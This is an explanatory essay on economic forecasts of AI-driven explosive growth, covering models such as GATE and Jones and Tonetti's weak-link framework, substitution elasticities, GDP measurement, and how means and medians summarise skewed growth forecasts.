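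*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, traces the idea to the mathematician Irving J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that an "ultra-intelligent machine" could design even better machines. AI companies now say they plan to have their models develop the next ones.

### The GATE model

GATE is the source of the 30 percent forecast at the top of Cunningham's list. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, connect three parts in a loop:

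- **Computing power:** Investment pays for more chips and for research that improves chips and software. Expanding chip production quickly is very expensive, and physical limits cap the total.
- **Automation:** The more computing power developers use to train AI, the more tasks it can do. In the default settings, automating every task takes about 63 billion times as much as the largest training run at the start of 2025, although better software supplies part of the increase.
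- **Production:** AI and human workers produce output together, and some of it goes back into chips and research.

In GATE, tasks are by default poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so unautomated tasks slow the economy down. Even so, the model's world economy is growing about 30 percent a year by 2035.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, found that growth in the model can exceed 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and that 30 percent growth requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of them. They then added three more cautious assumptions at once: investors are unsure how much AI can automate, companies capture only part of the value of their research, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. Growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

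The main reason to doubt the default path is the investment it requires. In GATE, an imaginary planner, rather than competing companies, decides how much to invest. The planner knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task, and invests to maximize consumers' long-run benefit. For 2025 it chose $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. Actual spending on computing hardware was about $200 billion a year, by the model's own starting estimate. If investors are assumed to be uncertain and research benefits only partly captured, the planned investment is still about 15 percent of world output.

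Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI, but they admit that they cannot fully explain it. The model's growth comes from AI investment, so the real economy cannot follow the default path without that investment. On the default path, the world economy also grows by 23 percent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely.

However, GATE also leaves out a source of faster growth, because its AI improves chips and software but not science and technology in general. Erdil and colleagues left this out partly because it would often produce growth that reaches infinity, which their method of calculating the best investment path cannot easily handle. The 30 percent figure therefore comes mostly from adding AI workers and excludes much of the feedback from research.

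In its documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts that do not represent its own expectations. In the post Cunningham quotes, Erdil says he expects 30 percent growth to take longer to arrive than in the model, which leaves it possible in later decades.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

Some supporters start with history rather than a model of AI. In the estimates Davidson uses, world economic growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than 6,000 years and the second about 500. If a similar pattern held, a third would bring growth to 30 percent a year within decades.

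David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. The curve reaches infinity by 2047, much as in the 40-year example. In a version that allows for random variation, the first year of 30 percent growth has a median of 2043 and an 80 percent chance of falling between 2034 and 2065.

The usual explanation is that better farming fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas improved farming again. This loop broke around 1880, when families in industrial countries began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Since then, income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2 percent a year. If companies could build AI workers, extra output would again bring extra workers.

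Critics doubt both the data and the explanation. Estimates of ancient output are highly uncertain. Most research on very long-run growth describes a single big change around the industrial revolution, with no smooth acceleration before or after it. Roodman found that growth during the industrial revolution was faster than his own model predicted.

Michael Kremer's work offers some support for the smooth version. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. But five regions is a small sample, and Eurasia may have led because it had better plants and animals to domesticate.

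A more basic problem with the 2047 forecast is that growth since 1960 has been much slower than the curve predicts. Supporters can explain this by the fall in birth rates, but the curve assumes that the population loop is still working, so the explanation also removes the reason to trust its dates. The history is some evidence that growth could accelerate if AI replaced workers, but it gives no evidence of when that might happen.

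The opposite forecast, of steady 2 percent growth for the rest of the century, is also hard to justify from theory. Davidson found that models that try to explain technical progress usually give constant growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value. If it is slightly higher, growth speeds up, and if it is slightly lower, growth dies away. He considers the most likely explanation for steady growth so far to be that a growing population kept supplying more researchers. That theory predicts that economic growth will fall below today's rate as population growth slows, unless something like AI takes the place of the additional researchers.

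A harder objection is that machines have taken over tasks for more than a century without speeding up growth. Korinek and Suh's model can reproduce this pattern. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows at a steady 2 percent. Faster growth therefore requires automation to speed up or to reach every task. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) weighs the same record against the possibility that automating intelligence will have broader effects than electricity or semiconductors did.

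### The probabilities

Two well-known estimates of the chance of explosive growth this century predate recent AI progress and are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021 Davidson put the chance at more than 10 percent. He estimated a chance of more than 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and a chance of more than a third that it would then cause explosive growth, and multiplied the two. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu judged the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth to be "about even", but warned against placing much confidence in that estimate.

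Both were far above the views of growth experts. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But the survey did not mention AI or ask about unlikely outcomes.

Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate rests partly on their view that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They point out that Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, but people smuggled out machines and designs anyway. The comparison is weak because Britain was trying to keep the technology from other countries while encouraging its use at home. A government worried about AI might restrict its use in domestic hospitals, courts and factories, which is easier than stopping smugglers. But most large economies would have to do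 the same for decades to hold back growth everywhere.

Another critique, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), describes both studies as useful thought experiments but limited in method. This is a fair objection to the precision of the figures, but it applies equally to arguments from the same economic theory that explosive growth is impossible.

More recent statements mostly avoid a single probability. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho suggested that anyone who puts the chance of 30 percent growth by 2100 below 1 percent or above 99 percent is probably overconfident. In Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040*, speakers said they expected growth of about 10 percent a year by 2035, and joked that economists would think this insanely high and AI researchers insanely low.

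Some people at AI companies expect far more. According to OODA Loop, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to include "economic doublings" in their picture of the 2030s, which would mean growth of 100 percent a year. Even GATE's default path remains far below that rate through 2035.

Davidson's estimate is easy to update because he separately estimated the chance of advanced AI by 2100 and the chance that growth would become explosive once such AI existed. His first figure, more than 30 percent, now looks low. The economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave a 14 percent chance that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030. Someone who now considers such AI almost certain this century, and keeps Davidson's second figure, would put the chance of explosive growth at more than a third. Progress in AI does much less to settle the second figure.

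## Whether tasks that AI cannot do would hold growth down

In the models that produce explosive growth, machines take over nearly all the work. Many economists accept those models but still expect moderate growth, because they think people will still be doing some essential tasks for decades and that those tasks will limit total output however cheap everything else becomes. How much they limit it depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, usually written *σ* (sigma).

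### How a scarce task limits output

Suppose a care home has two employees. One plans the residents' medication, the other hands it out, and each can serve ten residents. If neither task can replace the other, *σ* is 0, and the slower task limits how many residents the home can take. If AI takes over the planning at no cost, the home can still take only ten residents. It can take 20 once the former planner also hands out medication.

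If *σ* is 0.5, more of one task can partly make up for a shortage of the other:

output = 1 ÷ (1/*A* + 1/*B*)

Suppose output is 1 ÷ (1/*A* + 1/*B*), where *A* and *B* are the amounts of two tasks. With one unit of each, output is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. If AI supplies *A* without limit, 1/*A* falls to zero and output rises to 1. When the person who used to do *A* switches to *B*, *B* rises to 2 and output also rises to 2, four times its starting level.

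The same reasoning works for any number of tasks. If a share *s* of them becomes free and the people who did them move to the rest, output rises by a factor of:

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(1 ÷ (1 − *σ*))

| *σ* | Gain if half of tasks become free | Extra growth per year over 20 years | Gain if nine tenths become free | Extra growth per year over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 3.5% | 10 times | 12.2% |
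| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 5.1% | 27 times | 17.9% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 7.2% | 100 times | 25.9% |
| 0.7 | 10 times | 12.2% | 2,200 times | 46.8% |

As *σ* approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

Bottleneck tasks limit the size of the economy, and growth depends on how quickly the economy approaches that limit. A fourfold gain in output adds 7.2 percent a year if it takes 20 years, but only 2.8 percent if it takes 50. Even with permanent bottlenecks, growth could be explosive for a while before falling back to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they still do.

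The formula overstates the gain in a real economy because it assumes that people do every task at the start and that a former accountant is immediately as good at nursing as a nurse.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

The most detailed attempt to measure bottlenecks is *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). They call bottleneck tasks "weak links". The figures below come from their March 2026 draft, which they marked as preliminary. They published a newer version in November with the same subtitle, "How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion".

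They begin with a more pessimistic version of the formula, in which displaced workers do not move to other tasks. Its exponent is *σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*), and *s* is the automated tasks' share of GDP. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP. If AI produced unlimited software for free, GDP would rise by 2 percent with a *σ* of 0.5, and by about 0.9 percent with 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer.

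They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, for free. The formula gives a gain of about 19 percent with a *σ* of 0.3 and 50 percent with a *σ* of 0.5. These gains are small because nobody changes jobs. If the displaced office workers doubled the workforce in the remaining human jobs, the gain with a *σ* of 0.3 would be about 48 percent, close to the gain from raising *σ* to 0.5 without moving workers.

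To find out how weak links have behaved in the past, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in each decade. On this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They estimate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

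They also calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had. At least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, because better machines add little to productivity unless firms also use them for more tasks.

The historical estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement of how fast automation went. If it went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines' lead over people would shrink from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report this check and plan to repeat the exercise many times.

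### How slowly an explosion could arrive

Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation speeds up research and new ideas make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. In one version, machines keep improving at the pace of the whole private sector. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Machines improve as in the past | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
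|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income per person, compared with steady growth | 13% higher in 2060 | About 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but after 2100 | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| If people keep 3% of tasks for ever | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |

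In the slower version, nobody could tell for 75 years whether machines would eventually do every task. The faster version starts around 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the normal American rate, so its dates are too early even if the economy eventually follows such a path.

The slow version is less reassuring than it looks. Jones and Tonetti sum up the feedback between automation and ideas in one number, and growth explodes if that number is above 1. They give a shortcut for estimating it:

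feedback ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − *σ*)) ÷ growth of output

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With improvement of 0.5 percent, an automation rate of 1.7 percent, a *σ* of 0.3 and output growth of 3 percent, the shortcut gives a feedback of 0.98. The full model gives 0.95, and growth then climbs extremely slowly towards 19 percent a year. With a *σ* of 0.5, the shortcut gives 1.3, so growth would eventually explode even if past rates continued, though only in the distant future.

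Jones and Tonetti suggest several tasks that people may keep for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Output could still grow a great deal even if people kept such tasks permanently. If people kept 5 percent of tasks and machines did the rest without limit, output would rise about 8.5-fold from its 2023 level, assuming a *σ* of 0.3 and a starting point with 81 percent of tasks automated and 42 percent of income going to capital. That increase would take growth of 11 percent a year over 20 years, or 4.4 percent a year over 50.

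Critics mostly dispute the dates. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post, reports 13 percent growth by 2040 in the simulation's fastest path, so the simulation had become faster since March. Bayesian Investor still considers that too slow and expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the divide between the two camps to economists' belief in weak links.

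### What Jones now expects

In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2025) described one future in which AI transforms growth and another in which it is only the latest invention to keep growth at 2 percent. He admitted that a career spent studying steady 2 percent growth inclined him to the second view. He still expected profound change within 25 years, though not necessarily within five.

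In the Journal of Economic Perspectives in summer 2026, Jones placed the likely future between those two extremes. He thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, and he stresses that slowing a transformation does not cancel it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses the article, emphasises the slow start. That is consistent with Jones's argument, in which the gains come late.

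Jones also warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner, because growth requires strengthening nearly every link, while an attacker needs to break only one. In the abstract of the working paper, Jones gives the example of someone using AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system.

Since 30 June 2026, Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic, on leave from Stanford. According to his disclosure, the company approached him after the journal article had reached the proof stage. He also co-wrote the Anthropic Institute's scenarios. The fast growth in the extreme scenario does not contradict his own slow path, because that scenario is not a forecast and assumes a higher *σ* and far more investment.

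### Why past data may not settle *σ*

Jones and Tonetti take their value of 0.3 from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A review by Sebastian Gechert and co-authors, which combines many such studies, points to an average of 0.3. Alwyn Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits for *σ* because firms also respond to higher wages by automating whole tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks themselves are.

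Others measure substitution between kinds of work. Korinek and colleagues trace their value of 0.5 to a study by Anders Humlum that compared three broad groups of occupations. They also cite a study of occupations by Ariel Burstein, Eduardo Morales and Jonathan Vogel as an example of estimates above 1, at which scarce tasks would not limit growth.

Jones and Tonetti also cite the history of computers as evidence that tasks do not easily replace one another. Computing power has grown enormously, yet information technology's share of private business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If tasks replaced one another easily, firms would have shifted their spending towards whatever computers do well, and the share would have risen. The economist William Nordhaus treats a rising share as one sign of an approaching singularity.

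This is good evidence about the economy so far but weaker evidence about AI, partly because the answer depends on how one divides work into tasks. Jones and Tonetti define tasks so broadly that people have always needed them, such as tilling the soil, and treat the ox, the tractor and the satellite-guided tractor as different ways of doing the same task. Online banking made most visits to the bank counter unnecessary, without automating the clerk's job movement by movement. This looks like easy substitution if the task is defined as serving customers at the counter, but like automation if it is defined as moving customers' money.

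The price changes in past data are also small compared with those the formula assumes. The formula uses the same *σ* whether a task becomes 10 percent cheaper or almost free, but firms might hardly reorganise their work in the first case and reorganise it completely in the second. Reorganising takes time, so substitution is probably easier over 20 years than over two. But the easiest substitutions may come first, leaving tasks that nothing can replace.

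If AI made nine tenths of tasks free, output would rise 27-fold if *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.3, and 2,200-fold if it were 0.7. Both values lie within the range of published estimates for substitution between capital and labour. The evidence is therefore too imprecise for a forecaster to determine how high the ceiling on output is.

### Growth when AI can do every task

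In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Under these assumptions, no task is a permanent weak link. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it or without its value rising forever. His examples are producing energy and food, advancing science and keeping order. He calls other work "supplementary" because the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of it stays the same. He suggests that hospitality, literature, design and the work of academic economists may be supplementary.

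Restrepo proves that if computing power keeps growing, machines eventually take over every bottleneck, meaning all the work that growth depends on. If people kept one of these tasks, their work would become scarcer and more expensive every year, because computing power would grow while the number of people did not. Eventually it would be worth using computers for the task, however much computing power it required. People might keep the supplementary work, but growth does not depend on it.

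Output then rises in proportion to computing power. Restrepo notes that the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. If that pace continued, output would eventually grow at the same rate. If AI also did the research, and ideas became harder to find at the rate Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated for the United States, output would grow by about 40 percent a year.

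Labour's share of income falls towards zero in this economy, because no worker can earn more than it costs to have computers do the same job. Total wages are still higher than before AGI if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

Restrepo emphasises that his model produces no singularity. That result depends on his assumption that computing power grows at a given rate however rich the economy becomes. If a larger economy bought more chips, as it does in Epoch AI's GATE model, the growth of computing power could speed up. His model also gives no dates. It describes the economy after computing power has become abundant, and the path there could be gradual if automation is limited by a shortage of chips, or abrupt if it is limited by not knowing how to automate a task.

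### Limits that survive full automation

Even machines that can do everything need energy, land and materials. The weak-link formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a resource in fixed supply accounts for 5 percent of spending and everything else becomes free. Output could then rise to at most this many times its present level:

(1 ÷ 0.05)^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

The ceiling is 3.6 times the economy's starting size with a *σ* of 0.3 and 20 times with a *σ* of 0.5. At 30 percent growth, the economy would reach these ceilings after about 5 and 11 years, respectively. Scarce minerals slowed growth much more gently in Korinek and Suh's model because Korinek and Suh assumed that other inputs could always replace the minerals.

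Few resources are fixed in this strict sense, however. Restrepo expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy, and people use only a tiny part of the energy that reaches the Earth. Better technology could also get more output from each tonne of copper. But building power plants and mines takes years, and the supply of land in city centers is fixed.

The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the resources now in use could not support a century of growth at 3.5 percent, which would make the world economy about 30 times larger. If he is right, even that rate of growth depends on finding substitutes. At 30 percent a year, the economy would reach the same size in 13 years, so the world would have to find them almost eight times as fast.

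Research also depends on physical experiments, which take time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, eight of them in trials. AI that did all the thinking instantly would save two years, making development 25 percent faster. In the San Francisco talk, Jones pointed out that AI can also design better experiments and choose which to run next, so it might need fewer of them. But a trial that checks whether a drug is safe after five years would still take five years.

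Regulation can create a bottleneck that technology alone cannot remove. If the law says that a doctor must examine every patient, the number of doctors limits the number of patients, however good the AI is. If a doctor only has to sign off the AI's decision, each doctor can cover many more patients. A government can repeal such a rule quickly, but voters who trust doctors more than AI may not want it to.

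People may also prefer some things because a person made them. Jones points out that a phone can now beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, yet chess has never been more popular. He would rather watch Lionel Messi than a robot. Moll and Imas call such services relational goods. They argue that double-digit growth requires people to keep spending heavily on what machines make, but they expect people to spend part of their savings on things that machines do not fully produce.

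Restrepo thinks the preference for human workers is weaker than it seems. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best human ones, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and doubts that many people would insist on a human. The argument is more persuasive for medicine than for sport, where people pay largely to see human effort. No one knows how much of their income people will spend on services they want from humans when they are several times richer.

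### What GDP would show

Spending habits matter so much because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose machine-made goods grow by 50 percent a year and human services by 1 percent:

| Share of spending on machine-made goods | GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25.5% |
| 20% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 3.5% |

Machines are equally productive in all three rows. When *σ* is below 1, people spend a shrinking share of their income on whatever becomes cheap, so the economy moves down the table as machines improve. Measured growth can therefore slow while machine output is still growing explosively. A forecast of 3.5 percent GDP growth could be right even if AI transforms nearly everything people buy.

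AI is already hard to see in economic statistics. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) describes a calculation by Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who put US spending on AI computing power at about $250 billion a year, less than 1 percent of GDP. Computing capacity, however, was growing by more than 200 percent a year. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* reports their estimate that the AI sector's quality-adjusted output grew by roughly 2,600 percent a year.

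When prices fall this quickly, measured growth depends on which year's prices are used. If AI services all went directly to consumers, valuing the extra output at the old prices would add more than 20 percentage points to American growth in one year, while valuing it at the new prices would add about one point. Neither number is a good measure of how much better off people are, because 27 times as much AI does not bring 27 times the benefit.

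GDP also leaves out services that nobody pays for. If a family uses a free chatbot for its tax return instead of paying an accountant $300, GDP falls by $300, even though the family gets the same service and keeps the money. Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, economists at the University of Cambridge, list other things GDP misses, including changes in quality and in how firms work. They recommend statistics that track individual tasks and the results people get from them.

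The economist Philip Trammell thinks GDP's omission of free services could be fixed in principle, since statisticians could estimate their value and add it. A deeper problem is that GDP tracks prosperity well only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they become. In reality, tastes differ and people change how they divide their spending as they get richer, so the gap between GDP and prosperity grows as incomes rise and new products appear.

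Low GDP forecasts are still useful for government budgeting, because governments tax wages, profits and purchases, and a free chatbot brings in no revenue. A forecast of 3.5 percent growth may be right for a budget office but a poor guide to how much daily life will change.

### If no bottleneck task is left

AI that outperforms people at every task removes the weak links by definition. With such AI, Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth at every pace of improvement they assume, and Restrepo's model has no lasting human bottleneck. Economists who rely on weak links and those who expect an explosion therefore disagree mainly about how long it will take to develop such AI. Physical limits and people's preferences would remain as constraints, but neither depends on what AI can do.

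The argument applies more strongly to superintelligence that outperforms people only at cognitive tasks, because physical work would still be scarce. In Jones and Tonetti's example, free cognitive work adds 19 percent to GDP if nobody changes jobs and *σ* is 0.3, and doubles GDP if displaced workers change jobs and *σ* is 0.5. Spread over ten years, these gains would mean extra growth of 1.8 to 7.2 percent a year, not counting any help that AI gives in designing robots.

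How long the last tasks take to automate depends on why people still do them. Some skills that are easy for people, such as walking and handling objects, are hard to automate, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. The remaining tasks may be the hardest. But as everything else becomes cheap, people spend a growing share of their income on these tasks, which increases the reward for automating them. Superintelligent AI could also work on automating them.

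At past rates of automation, machines would need many decades to take over most of the tasks people still do. If they took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, as in Jones and Tonetti's estimate for private business, the human share of tasks would take about 170 years to fall from 19 percent to 1 percent. At the computer industry's rate of 4 percent a year, it would take about 70 years. If AI could do any task and took over a quarter of the remaining ones each year, the same fall would take about 10 years.

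## What the mean and the median each report when outcomes are very unequal

Nobody knows whether the last human tasks will take ten years to automate or more than a century. A forecaster who takes both possibilities seriously assigns a large chance to ordinary growth and a small chance to explosive growth, and usually has to summarize them in one number. The median of such a distribution can be close to ordinary growth while the mean is far higher.

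Suppose an economy has a 90 percent chance of growing by 2 percent a year for the next 20 years and a 10 percent chance of growing by 30 percent a year. These are round numbers for illustration, not anyone's forecast.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median growth | The more likely of the two rates | 2% a year |
| Mean growth | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 | 4.8% a year |
| Median output after 20 years | 1.02^20 | 1.49 times today's |
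| Mean output after 20 years | 0.9 × 1.49 + 0.1 × 190 | 20.3 times today's |
| Steady growth that would produce the mean output | 20.3^(1/20) − 1 | 16.3% a year |

A forecaster could honestly publish either 4.8 or 16.3 percent as the mean forecast. But if the economy grew steadily by 4.8 percent a year, it would be 2.6 times its present size after 20 years, about an eighth of the mean output.

### How compounding changes the mean

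If possible futures are ranked from slowest to fastest growth, converting each growth rate into output after 20 years changes the numbers but not the order, so the middle one stays in the middle. A median growth rate therefore converts directly into median output. The mean depends on how far apart the futures are, and compounding widens the gaps. In the example, the fast growth rate is 15 times the slow one, but after 20 years the fast economy is 128 times the size of the slow one.

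The gap between the two means widens with time, although the odds stay the same:

| Years ahead | Mean output (today = 1) | Steady growth that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 9.5% |
| 20 | 20.3 | 16.3% |
| 50 | About 50,000 | 24.1% |

The boom accounts for 93 percent of mean output after 20 years, so the mean depends mostly on how fast output grows in the boom and how long the boom lasts, which nobody can forecast. If output grew by 25 percent a year in the boom instead of 30, the mean would fall from 20.3 to 10. If growth were 30 percent for ten years and then returned to 2 percent, the mean would be 3.

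The median has the opposite weakness. It does not change as the chance of a boom rises from zero to just under a half, and then it jumps:

| Chance of 30% growth | Median growth | Mean growth | Mean output after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.3% | 3.4 times today's |
| 10% | 2% | 4.8% | 20 times |
| 25% | 2% | 9.0% | 49 times |
| 49% | 2% | 15.7% | 94 times |
| 51% | 30% | 16.3% | 98 times |

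A government that watched only the median outcome would see no change even if the chance of a boom rose from 1 in 100 to nearly 1 in 2.

Combining the median forecasts for separate periods can also give the wrong median for the whole span. If each of the next two decades independently has a 30 percent chance of a boom, the median forecast for each decade is no boom. But the chance of at least one boom is 51 percent, so the median forecast for the two decades together includes a boom. Anyone who compounds separate median forecasts for the late 2020s and the late 2040s into a figure for 2050 risks this error.

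### A faster boom in the economists' forecast

If the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected rapid AI progress to bring the Anthropic Institute's 15.4 percent growth instead of 3.3 percent, their weighted average forecast would rise from about 2.5 to 4.2 percent. The median would rise only from about 2.4 to 2.6 percent, assuming a bell curve around each scenario's forecast about as wide as the survey's results suggest. It would change so little because the slow and moderate scenarios together have 86 percent of the probability.

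This substitution overstates the effect on the mean, because 15.4 percent is growth in a single year and the survey asked about average growth over five years. The extreme scenario leaves GDP 32 percent higher at the start of 2030 than it would be without AI. That implies growth of roughly 8 percent a year over the survey's five years, which makes the weighted average 3.1 percent. Even this smaller change in the mean would matter to a finance ministry, but the median would barely move.

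### RAND's simulations

Sytsma's report for RAND shows the same pattern in a full growth model. The report compares an "Agent World", where AI can replace any worker, with a "Tool World", where AI only helps people work. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different inputs.

| Result over 2025–2045 | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
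| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The mean gap between the two worlds is 3.8 percentage points a year and the median gap is 2.6. The difference is larger for levels. If both economies grew steadily at their mean rates, Agent World would be about 2.1 times as large as Tool World by 2045. At the median rates, it would be about 1.7 times as large. But mean GDP in Agent World is 3.55 times as large, because in a few runs it ends up several orders of magnitude ahead. With 1,000 runs, a single run in which Agent World finished 1,000 times larger would add 1 to the average ratio. (Elsewhere in the report, Sytsma rounds the ratio to three, 3.6 or nearly four.)

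It would be a mistake to read these results as probabilities. Sytsma chose a range for each uncertain input and used a sampling method that spreads the runs across all the ranges:

| Input | Range | Sytsma's description of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP invested in computing hardware | 0.3% to 10% | Limited |
| Human workers that one AI worker can match | 1 to 10 | No direct evidence |
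| Human researchers that one AI researcher can match | 1 to 20 | No direct evidence |
| AI workers per unit of computing power | 0.00001 to 0.01 | No direct evidence |
| Earliest year in which AI can copy itself | 2026 to 2030 | Pure speculation |
| Change in how fast ideas get harder to find | −0.03 to 0.03 | Pure speculation |

Spreading model runs evenly over an input's range is a good way to explore what the model can do, but it does not imply a belief that every value is equally likely. The number of AI workers per unit of computing power affects the results more than any other input, and its range covers a factor of 1,000. If the runs are spread evenly over the values themselves, 90 percent of them use a value above 0.001, compared with only a third if they are spread evenly over powers of ten. Neither choice rests on evidence about AI, but the two could produce very different means.

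Sytsma found that changing the last input in the table by 0.01 moves the growth gap by almost one percentage point near the middle of the input's range and by up to three points near the ends. A slightly wider range would therefore have produced more extreme runs and a higher mean.

Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2 percent of the runs, those with scarce computing power and inefficient agents. That figure is a share of the combinations tried, not the probability that AI agents will slow growth. Sytsma presents the two worlds as boundaries for discussion, not predictions, and the means and medians are best read the same way.

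### How the survey handles extreme forecasts

Unlike simulation runs, survey answers express beliefs, but researchers still have to decide how to combine them. Karger and colleagues asked each person for a median growth forecast, a 10th percentile that growth has a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a 90th percentile that it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. They combined the answers in two ways.

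For their main results, they took the median of everyone's answers at each percentile separately. The economists' 90th percentile in these results is the middle economist's answer, however high the answers above it are. For the pooled distribution, the researchers drew a curve through each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so that a person who expects a boom adds some probability to the tail. The pooled tail is longer:

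| Economists' forecast of GDP growth | 90th percentile, median answer | 90th percentile, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, all futures | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | 7.0% | 8.4% |

Suppose nine forecasters are certain that growth will be 2 percent and a tenth is certain it will be 30 percent. The median of their answers is 2 percent at every percentile, so the 30 percent forecast doesn't appear in the results. Pooling their distributions instead gives a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth, as in the running example.

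If each forecaster already judges uncertainty well, averaging their curves typically gives a distribution that is too wide. Karger and colleagues use medians for their main results because they cite research suggesting that combining percentiles gives more accurate forecasts. Medians are sensible for predicting next year's growth but less suitable for a rare event that only a minority expects, because the minority's forecasts drop out of the result whether or not the reasons behind them are good.

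The choice of curve also largely determines the probability of an extreme outcome when there are only three answers to fit. For GDP, the researchers used the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is symmetrical and has very thin tails. The median economist's answers for the late 2040s under rapid progress were 1.0, 3.5 and 7.0 percent, with a larger gap above the middle answer than below it. A normal curve that matches the two outer answers gives a 0.5 percent chance of growth above 10 percent, while a lopsided curve that passes through all three gives 1.7 percent.

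A forecast reported only at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles can also omit a possible boom. Someone who sees a 9 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth, and otherwise expects 2 percent, would correctly answer 2 percent at all three. Someone who expects 2 percent and thinks a boom is impossible would give the same answers. Yet the first person's mean forecast for output after 20 years is 18.5 times today's level, while the second person's is 1.5 times.

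Karger and colleagues capped growth in the pooled distributions at 10 percent a year so that a few very high forecasts would not dominate the variance. In the running example, this cap would lower growth in the boom from 30 to 10 percent. Mean growth would fall from 4.8 to 2.8 percent, and mean output after 20 years would fall from 20.3 to 2.0 times today's.

The researchers report the probability of growth above the 10 percent cap. If AI progress is rapid, economists put it at about 1.5 percent in 2025–2029 and 5.0 percent in 2045–2049. Across all scenarios, their estimates are close to zero for the first period and 0.9 percent for the second. AI experts put it at 10.4 percent in the late 2040s if progress is rapid.

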